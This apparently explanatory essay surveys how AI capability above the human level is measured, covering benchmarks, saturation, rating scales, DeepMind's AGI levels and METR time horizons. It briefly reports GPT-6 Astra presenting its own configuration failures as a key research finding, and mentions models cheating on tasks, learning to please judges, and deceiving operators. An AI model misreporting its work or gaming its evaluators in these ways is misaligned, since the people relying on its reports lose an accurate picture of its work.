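# Measuring AI Above the Human Level: Capability Scales and Evaluation Beyond Human Judges

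## Why tests and scales run out at the human level

Measuring AI above the human level means ranking, testing and supervising AI systems on work they do better than the people who would normally set and mark the test. Outside a few board games, the problem is recent. While the systems were worse than people, people could set the standard and judge the results. Chip Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes how a fraud-detection model was considered good if it matched professional fraud analysts, and a diagnostic model if it agreed with experienced doctors. Once the model is better than the analysts, a disagreement no longer shows which side is wrong.

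Researchers usually compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a typical benchmark, though harder than most. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects. The tasks include translating a Palmyrene tombstone inscription and giving the number of tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The person who writes each question also supplies the correct answer, and these answers form the answer key. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require an exact answer. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares each response with the key and allows for differences of form, such as a decimal in place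 of a fraction. The score is the percentage of responses that match.

Many benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. How a model compares depends on which people are in that group. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had models play the video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models win over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the leading model wins 20%, against an estimated 85% for top human players. A baseline of casual players would presumably be far below 85%, and the same model might then be mistaken for superhuman, meaning better than every human at the task.

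### Where people limit a test

A test needs people who can write questions hard enough for the models it measures. Humanity's Last Exam drew its questions from nearly 1,000 experts at more than 500 institutions, offered $500,000 in prizes, and accepted only questions that several leading models of the time failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which reviewers cut to the final 2,500. Each new generation of models makes this filter harder to pass, until few people can write a question that they can answer but the models can't.

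One way around this limit is to use questions that nobody can answer yet. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends this, and Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Such problems are hard to find, and a handful of them won't give a neat percentage score.

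Someone also has to know the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the system under test. For an exam question, an expert normally supplies it, so the answer key is only as accurate as the expert.

Long or open-ended work has no answer key, because there are too many good essays, designs and research plans to list in advance. A person must read the result and judge it. Automatic tests can check some aspects of programming work by running the code and comparing its output with the expected output. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such tests with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Reviewers decided whether code from AI agents was fit to merge into a real project without substantial extra work. They looked for faults in the core logic. They also looked for thin test coverage, missing documentation and breaches of the project's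 formatting rules, all of which a program can have even if it passes every test of its output.

Human review is slow, which keeps samples small. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* accepts this limit for long, messy tasks such as running a small shop, where evaluators may have to step in during the task and read the agent's logs afterwards. Using existing judges takes less work. Official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' solutions, and Epoch AI suggests doing the same with law reviews, conference prizes and short-story contests. All of these methods still depend on human judges, who can reliably mark only work they can follow.

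### Saturation and errors in the answer key

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Huyen traces the early cases. GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks from 2018, lasted about a year before its designers needed a harder successor. MMLU, a broad set of exam questions from 2020, lasted until 2024, and leading models now score above 90% on it. By May 2026, Epoch AI considered GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, clearly saturated too. FrontierMath followed in 2024 with much harder mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

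Scores on HLE rose quickly from a low start, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 25.3% for the later GPT-5. HLE's organisers expected this, and noted that earlier benchmarks had gone from near zero to near perfect in a short time.

Small differences between scores mean little near the top of a test's range. On a 100-question test, scores of 98% and 99% differ by one question, which luck can decide. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse. If the key is wrong on 125 questions in a 2,500-question benchmark, or 5%, a system that answers everything correctly will score only 95%. A system that scores 97% must have given the key's wrong answer on at least 50 questions, either because the key leaked into its training data or because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions. A higher score above 95% is therefore evidence that a system is worse, or at least contaminated.

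Filtering for difficulty can concentrate these errors. If a key is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly will appear to fail it, and the question will pass a filter designed to keep whatever models fail. If, for illustration, 2% of HLE's 70,000 attempts had a wrong key, nearly all of those 1,400 would pass the filter and make up about 11% of the 13,000 that remained. Expert review is meant to remove them, and the HLE organisers also invited public corrections after release. But a reviewer checking a question at the edge of a field needs to know the field about as well as the question's author. Benchmark quality is also poor more generally. Of eight benchmarks that Epoch AI reviewed for its October 2026 brief, Mantell and Stewart list one as verified, three as flawed and four as having too little information for a verdict.

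### Placing a mark and showing that a system has reached it

Deciding where to put marks above "human level" on a scale is a separate problem from telling whether a particular system has reached one, though people often confuse the two. Similarly, anyone can define 5,000 degrees by extending a temperature scale upwards, but a glass thermometer melts long before that, so measuring such heat takes a different instrument.

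Levels of AI capability above the human level can be easy to define but hard to test. "Better than a hundred experts working together for a year" is a reasonably clear level, and some definitions of artificial superintelligence (a general system above human performance on nearly all tasks) require something similar. But to establish that a system had reached it, someone would have to assemble the experts, pay them for a year, and find a judge able to compare the two results. Conversely, a program can beat every human player of a game by a wide and well-measured margin without anyone having a name for the level it has reached.

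### Measuring, supervising and the cost of checking

Measuring what a system can do differs from supervising what it does. A measurement can use a sample of tasks, take weeks, and tolerate some grading errors if they average out. Supervision deals with the actual work, often while it is in progress, and missing even one error may have serious consequences. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. According to Huyen, measurement and supervision are connected because scalable oversight is mainly about training models more capable than people, and trainers first need a reliable way to evaluate those models.

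Evaluation and training both need a judge, and a judge's mistakes do more damage in training. People tend to favour longer answers, for example. In an evaluation, that bias gives a wordy model a somewhat better score than it deserves. If developers train a model on the same people's judgments, the model learns to be wordy, and with enough training it will learn whatever else pleases them without improving the answer.

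Either job is possible only because checking an answer is sometimes far easier than finding it. For example, suppose someone looks for two smaller whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on). The first prime that works is the twenty-third, 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication and doesn't require knowing how it was found. For numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, while trying the primes in order would take longer than the Sun will last. A weak judge, meaning a person or model less capable at the task than the system it assesses, can therefore check some very strong work.

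Much other work is hard to check. A gibberish summary of a book is easy to reject, but if a bad summary reads well, the judge may have to read the book to spot it. Claims that something is absent are even harder to check. One input that crashes a program proves that the program has a flaw, but proving that it has none means covering every possible input. The difficulty also depends on which stage the judge looks at. In Huyen's example, anyone can see the result of a chess game, but not everyone can judge the quality of a single move.

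### From scores to scales

Percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable, since 60% on a hard test may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. An item response model deals with this by giving each solver an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, b. The chance that the solver succeeds depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

This is the logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A lead of 2 units raises it to 88%, a lead of 4 to 98.2%, and a lead of 6 to 99.8%. The first two units add 38 percentage points, but going from 4 to 6 adds less than two, so scores saturate. If a system solves every task in the set, the best-fitting ability is infinite, because a larger number always fits slightly better, and only harder tasks can fix that.

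*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a curve of this kind to put many benchmarks on one scale. A benchmark's difficulty is the midpoint of its curve. The Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this work. A single scale is possible because scores on nominally different subjects are highly correlated, for reasons that remain unclear, as Epoch AI explains in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

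A serious objection to reading distances off such a scale is that, as the essay *General capability* argues, benchmark data may be only ordinal. Ordinal data can rank one model above another but can't establish how much better it is. The logistic model produces distances, but they come from the assumed shape of the curve. Stretching the ability axis in one place and bending the curve to match would leave every prediction the same. So a claim that progress has doubled in speed, or that one system is as far above experts as experts are above novices, needs a further argument that equal steps on the axis are equal in reality.

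Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve with an opponent in place of the task:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^−(A's rating − B's rating)/400)

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With a lead of 400 points, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. With a lead of 800, it is about 99%. Statisticians call the underlying model Bradley-Terry. It requires only a rule for deciding who won, not a question-writer or an answer key. But the ratings are relative. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so we can relate the ratings to human ability only if the players include humans or programs with a known record against humans.

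Forecasts need a different kind of score because a forecaster gives a probability, while the event either happens or doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. If the true chance is 80%, this forecaster will average 0.16, compared with 0.20 for claiming certainty of rain and 0.25 for saying 50%. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, forecasters do best on average by honestly reporting the probability they believe. Confidence should also be scored separately because it can differ greatly from accuracy. On HLE, a well-calibrated model would be right half the time when it claimed 50% confidence. Most models had calibration errors of more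 than 70 percentage points on the organisers' measure.

### The uneven profile of AI in late 2026

AI systems have not passed the human level everywhere at once, which makes measuring them harder. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the model Claude, announced the result on 20 November 2026. Three days earlier, Epoch AI had published its latest attempt to hand over its own work to AI. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none of them met, on any task, the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

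An earlier round in October used 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got roughly the context a new employee would get, its own workspace and one unaided attempt. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. The faults were often errors of judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

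Hong tested six models in November, and even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks, fell short of the employee standard. Paid freelance work shows a similar gap between exam scores and usable results, though the gap is closing. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, people compare AI deliverables with a professional's. The share judged at least as good has risen from 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5.

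Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls this profile "jagged", meaning that a system is often at expert level but well behind people in places that are hard to predict. This unevenness makes "human level" a poor name for a single point on a scale, because one system can be far above that point on some tasks and below it on others. The strengths also tend to lie where answers are easy to check, probably because an automatic check used to grade a model can also be used to train it.

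Epoch's hand-graded tasks also have a ceiling. A score of 100% would mean that the work is good enough to automate, and the test could not measure any improvement beyond that. Hong and colleagues have already removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

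## Google DeepMind's levels, from unskilled adults to large groups of experts

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid for grading AI systems against people. Experts were already arguing over whether language models counted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions and noted that many don't specify which tasks or which people they mean. They proposed a series of levels, like the ones engineers use for self-driving cars, instead of a yes-or-no question. They published the grid at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024 and have since renamed level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

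| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators | online services that pay people to do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
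| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none (this cell is artificial superintelligence, or ASI) |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means literate adults who are fluent in English, so a level 3 system writes at least as well as 90% of them. The levels depend only on how well a system performs, not on how it works inside or whether anyone has deployed it. They leave out physical tasks.

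A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general system does a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills, and is rated at the level it reaches on most of them. Morris and colleagues therefore put ChatGPT at level 1 in September 2023, although they thought it competent at short essays and simple code. By the same rule, a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would not be rated superhuman as a general system if it still couldn't write a research report that an employer would accept.

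The grid's two columns are a crude measure of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid in 2025 for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality for AI agents instead.

### Why Deep Blue is a level below Stockfish

Level 4 includes IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Level 5 includes the chess program Stockfish and AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Morris and colleagues also put AlphaFold at level 5 because it predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids better than the world's top scientists can.

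The DeepMind researchers call the placements approximate and don't explain the ones for games. Those placements may reflect whether the best people could still sometimes win. Deep Blue lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo lost one of five against Lee, while no one has a realistic chance against Stockfish.

A short match is also weak evidence of superiority. If two players are exactly equal and draw half their games, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Deep Blue would therefore have been nearly as likely to beat Kasparov if it was at about his level as if it was slightly above it.

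Other writers are less strict. *AI as IA* (2025) counts Deep Blue as a narrow superintelligence, and a later Google DeepMind paper calls AlphaGo superhuman. The wording "outperforms 100% of humans" could mean that a system must beat the best person either on average or almost every time.

Morris and colleagues think level 5 may also cover a wider range of tasks than the levels below. A system that can do something no person can do outperforms everyone by definition. Their examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making high-quality predictions from very large amounts of data, and communicating with animals. Percentiles are of little use for such tasks because every person scores zero. A system that correctly interprets one whale call in fifty outperforms 100% of humans, and so does one that interprets them all.

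### No benchmark and no pass mark

Morris and colleagues did not build a test for the grid. They left open which tasks should make up the general column and how many of them a system must pass. They expected the required share to be very high but probably below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also left open whether the people in the comparison may use tools, including AI tools. They suggested that the useful comparison for a self-driving car may be a driver with modern safety aids.

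The missing pass mark matters most for systems with uneven abilities, such as current ones. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks and a system beats every human on 930 of them. It would count as a superintelligence if the pass mark were 90%, but not if it were 95%.

Testers can more easily show that a system has not reached a level than that it has. To rule out a general level, they need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues therefore wanted a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. A system that passed most of the tasks, including new ones, would count as general for practical purposes.

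Google DeepMind has since begun to fill the gap, though mostly within the human range. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and a large sample of adults, then reporting the percentage of people each system beats on each faculty. Good tests are still scarce for learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking). In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon on the competition site Kaggle to develop some.

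The highest profile that Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. They note that matching the best person in the sample would be a stronger test, but that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Even that test would show little about humanity as a whole, because a random sample of 1,000 adults has about a 0.1% chance of including anyone from the top one in a million. There is also no world championship to identify the best people at planning or at reading others' intentions, as there is in chess.

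### One mark for everything above the best person

The grid divides the middle of the human range finely but does not divide the range above human performance. Suppose chess program A has an Elo rating 20 points above the best human player's, and program B has one 800 points above. A would score about 53% against that player, and B would score about 99% against either the player or A. The grid puts both programs at level 5, although A is much closer in strength to the best human player than to B.

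Percentiles already lose detail near the top of the human range. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 99th percentile is 2.3 standard deviations above the median, and the best person in a million is another 2.4 above that. Levels 2 and 3 together cover the range from the median to the 99th percentile, while level 4 alone covers the rest of the human range.

A regulator could not tell from the grid whether a level 5 system was still improving. This is awkward because Morris and colleagues also want the levels to help assess risk. They expect job losses to become a serious concern at level 3 of the general column, and they place many of the worries about existential risk, such as systems that deceive their operators, at levels 4 and 5.

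### Raising the bar to large groups of experts

In June 2026, another Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), set a higher bar. Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-authored both this paper and the original grid. *From AGI to ASI* uses "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, which is level 2 of the grid's general column. Under its definition, an ASI must exceed large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. The paper treats both as informal marks on a continuum, an idea taken from Legg-Hutter intelligence, a theoretical score averaged over all computable tasks.

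Google DeepMind chose groups partly to avoid having to separate individuals from collectives. One AI system may run as millions of copies at once, so comparing the system with one person can be misleading. Google DeepMind counts the best result that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether it comes from one brilliant member or the whole team.

Their more concrete version requires the system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system should also be faster, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. With 30,000 experts and a tenfold speedup, the system would have one year to outperform 300,000 years of expert work.

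The comparison group is set in 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, which raises the standard for "better than humans." In the extreme case, a group of people could match an ASI at anything by building an ASI and asking it for the answer. Genewein and colleagues judge that their 2010 group could not do this in ten years. The group would start two years before AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom.

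Genewein and colleagues also consider a "human obsolescence" definition, in which the system alone performs virtually as well as the system working with a large group of people. This bar is higher, possibly much higher, because people with AI tools may keep contributing something long after the AI has passed every unaided group. They prefer the 2010 version, partly because the obsolescence version makes it easy to forget that humans are still needed to direct an ASI towards results that humans find worthwhile.

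Many levels of ability lie between a median person and 30,000 experts. Genewein and colleagues remark that a system at expert level, but no higher, across a broad set of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, presumably because no single person is an expert in everything. They make no finer distinctions because their paper doesn't need them. As a result, a system that beat every individual at nearly everything but lost to large research teams would be an ASI under the definition in Morris and colleagues' Google DeepMind paper, but not yet under the one in Genewein and colleagues'.

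The higher bar divides the superhuman range in two, but the upper part is still open-ended. Genewein and colleagues admit that testing a system against a large group of experts would be impractical. They conclude that people might not easily recognise an ASI, particularly if they gave it only mundane tasks.

Historical evidence can partly substitute for the experiment. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without proving it, so the human side's failure is already on record. An AI system that solves such a problem has arguably met the standard on that one task, though the mathematicians were never a coordinated team of 30,000, and in this case one of them was working with the AI. In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested another historical test, which Genewein and colleagues quote. The test is whether an AI system could have come up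 with general relativity from what Einstein knew in the early 1900s. Hassabis thought the systems of 2025 clearly could not. A fair test would require training a capable model without any text that gives away the later physics. Neither kind of evidence covers "virtually all tasks", since famous problems come mostly from mathematics and science.

### Scales that stop at the human level

Some designers deliberately end their scales at human ability. The AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), consist of nine scales, including language, creativity, problem solving and manipulation of objects, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means reproducing every aspect of the human ability.

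The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two main reasons for tying the scales to people. Policy makers can understand a comparison with human abilities, whereas a benchmark score means little to them. Human abilities also change slowly, so the scales should stay useful until AI surpasses the full human range. This suits the OECD's purpose of working out what AI means for jobs and schools. A later paper (OECD, 2026) compares the ratings with what each occupation requires to estimate which occupations are most exposed.

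The OECD's levels rise with the difficulty and variety of the tasks a system can handle, so a system that does an easy task very well is still rated low. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates programs that are superhuman at narrow jobs, such as planning logistics, at only level 2 for problem solving. AlphaZero, which is at the top of the Google DeepMind grid, is a level 3 example for creativity. The OECD's experts rated AI at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales, but those ratings date from November 2024 and are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

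The OECD criticises "outperforms 100% of humans" as "abstract and difficult to measure in practice". The criticism is fair, but the OECD's own upper levels have much the same problem. Many lack adequate tests, so experts estimate where AI stands. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales use average people as the baseline while others use experts. It may later add "qualitatively superhuman" abilities, meaning things people can't do at all rather than familiar things done faster or more accurately.

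Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) also stop at the human level in *A Definition of AGI*, but they give AI systems a percentage score. They define AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed, from a well-established theory of human intelligence, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

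They stop there because they want to describe one capable person, not "a superhuman aggregate" of all educated people's knowledge. Nobody could meet that standard, so it would be an odd definition of human-level AI. They define superintelligence separately, as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and give it no score.

The ceiling keeps great strength in one ability from making up for weakness in another. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025, so a model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher there. This is sensible for measuring how close AI is to a complete human mind, but the total can't show how far AI has gone beyond one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the total can mislead even below the ceiling, since a system could score 90% while being unable to remember anything new. They recommend also publishing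 the score for each ability.

### Which people to compare with

People who claim that a system is "better than humans" can often choose which humans to compare it with. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that "better than the average human" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort each side is allowed. The choice can matter financially, because declaring that AGI has arrived may raise a company's valuation or trigger regulation. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that "human" is not a well-defined standard because people differ so much in education, culture and access to tools.

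A system's level on the Google DeepMind grid can change by two depending on the group it is compared with. If 1% of adults can program and a model is exactly as good as the median programmer, it is at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which is level 2, but at the 99.5th percentile of all adults, which would seem to be level 4. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, so their 99th percentile is not the same as the original grid's.

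Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as level 3 because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But by their own rule, the comparison should be with people who have the relevant skill, and most people have never learned to draw well.

The usual reply is to name the group, as all these authors do in some form. This lets other evaluators see the choice and repeat the test with different people, though it doesn't remove the choice. Aguilera Briones would also record who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. Aguilera Briones tested the method on the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under a definition based on task performance, and not under one based on psychological testing. Aguilera Briones did all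 the scoring alone, so the trial shows how the method works more than it settles whether the claim is true.

The objection has less force at the very top. The best chess player in the world is the same person whether the comparison group is all adults, all chess players or all grandmasters. Level 5 still leaves open how much time, help and technology that person may have. Genewein and colleagues make an arbitrary but explicit choice of ten years, tens of thousands of colleagues and 2010 equipment.

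### Whether to measure against people at all

A more basic complaint is that human ability is a poor standard for general intelligence. *The Relativity of AGI* argues that people are not general in any formal sense, because their skills fit the narrow range of tasks found in their environment and culture. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) similarly argues that computers can run any algorithm a person uses, as well as some that people can't carry out. It suggests that AI may already be smarter than any human if intelligence means average performance over all possible problems.

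Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so there is nowhere else to start. Another reply is that an average over all possible problems includes a vast number of problems that nobody cares about. Genewein and colleagues suggest that if that set seems too broad, it could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest. People would then still decide which tasks to test, even if AI systems were no longer measured against human performance.

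I find these replies convincing as a defence of human level as a landmark.

They don't help measure how far above it a system is, because that distance can't be worked out from the best person's performance alone.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, object for a different reason. They argue that benchmarks steer development, so contests between an AI and a person, each working alone, encourage developers to build replacements for people. Such contests give little credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or helping a colleague learn. Kulveit and colleagues cite earlier research in which improving an AI's solo accuracy could make a human-AI team perform worse, because people struggled to predict how the more complex model would behave.

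They propose testing teams of people and AI. Their suggested first trial would compare four ways of fixing real faults in open-source programs: a software developer alone, an AI alone, the two working together live, and the two passing work back and forth. They concede that such trials are slow, expensive and noisy, and that tests of AI alone are still necessary. They would screen systems with cheap tests of the AI alone and save trials with people mainly for systems close to deployment.

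This design would also give a rough test of the "human obsolescence" definition. If the team does better than the AI alone, the person is still adding something, and the gap between the two scores measures how much. A gap of zero is harder to interpret because the participants may be bad at working with AI, a skill that Kulveit and colleagues say evaluators need to measure. The gap also can't be used to compare systems once people have nothing to add, because every more capable system would score zero too.

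## Scales measured in human time, headcount and gaps between experts

A scale can go past the best individual and still use people as its unit. Its designers can give people more time, add more people, or extend upwards the gap between an ordinary professional and a top one.

### Time limits and group sizes

In 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed classifying AI systems by comparing them with human experts working under a time limit. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI must be able to recognise objects in pictures and tell whether a sentence is grammatical. A one-hour AGI must be able to sit exams, diagnose patients and write short articles, while a one-month AGI must be able to supervise large projects and make scientific discoveries. Ngo thought the systems of early 2023 were one-second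 AGIs and close to one-minute AGIs.

The time limit applies only to the people. Ngo also disregarded how much computing power the system uses, because he expected that a system able to do a task could usually do it with little of it. He predicted that the first 100-minute AGI would be far better than any person at one-minute tasks. The same system can therefore be superhuman at short tasks and worse than experts at long ones.

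Raising t eventually adds little to the scale. Ngo thought a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. That assumption is doubtful in mathematics, where finding the right way to split a problem is often the hard part. A system might be able to prove every step of a famous theorem in an afternoon if given the steps, but never come up with them itself.

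Ngo added a headcount to describe systems more capable than any individual. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. He usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (one year, eight billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year. The Google DeepMind comparison with tens of thousands of experts over ten years also combines a time and a headcount, but it further specifies the technology the experts may use.

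A test for a (one month, five)-AGI might include finding security flaws in a web browser. Evaluators would give five specialists a month, give the system the same browser, and compare the numbers of confirmed flaws. Repeating this for 100 different tasks, with a new team each time, would take 500 person-months, or about 42 person-years. Even then, the system would have faced only one team per task, and the definition requires it to beat any five people. Similarly, a (t, 1)-AGI has to beat any one person, which makes it harder to achieve than a plain t-AGI, which only has to beat most experts.

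The number of people and the time they have can't be multiplied into one measure. Five people working for a month and one person working for five months do the same amount of labour, but the team will do better if the work splits into parallel parts, and the individual may do better if each step depends on the last. The scale also can't rank two systems if one beats 1,000 people who have a day but loses to three people who have a year, and the other does the reverse.

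Another difficulty is that experts bring years of preparation to a short task. A chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move draws on decades of practice. Tasks that take a person the same amount of time also vary in how hard they are for AI. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new type of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the designer spends that month developing concepts that nobody has written down.

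### How METR measures a time horizon

METR also uses human working time as its unit, but it has timed people and tested models on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model can run. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

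METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who average about five years of experience, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The model makes six separate attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

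METR next fits a logistic curve, the flattened S used for benchmark scores, to the model's successes and failures. The horizontal axis is the logarithm of human time. In ordinary hours, with t for the length of a task and h for the horizon, the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any k. Suppose a model succeeds in 94% of attempts at 15-minute tasks, 80% at one-hour tasks, 50% at four-hour tasks and 20% at 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 and k = 1 fits all of these results. For the one-hour tasks, for example, it gives 1/(1 + 1/4), or 80%. The model therefore has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Real results are more scattered, so the fitting program computes the curve closest to them.

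A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The people in the comparison are new to each task. METR likens them to new hires or freelancers, who take longer than someone who already knows the project. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day.

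### The measurements of 2026 and their ceiling

In its 2025 announcement introducing the measure, METR reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months for six years. Growth has since been faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

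The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had enlarged the set in January, but few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. In March the set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate drops below half. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". METR also warned then that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

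METR published a new version in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase per year.

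The update went beyond the old ceiling by adding much longer tasks, but their lengths are partly estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original tasks. Cotra had already noted in March that METR more often had to guess the human time for long tasks.

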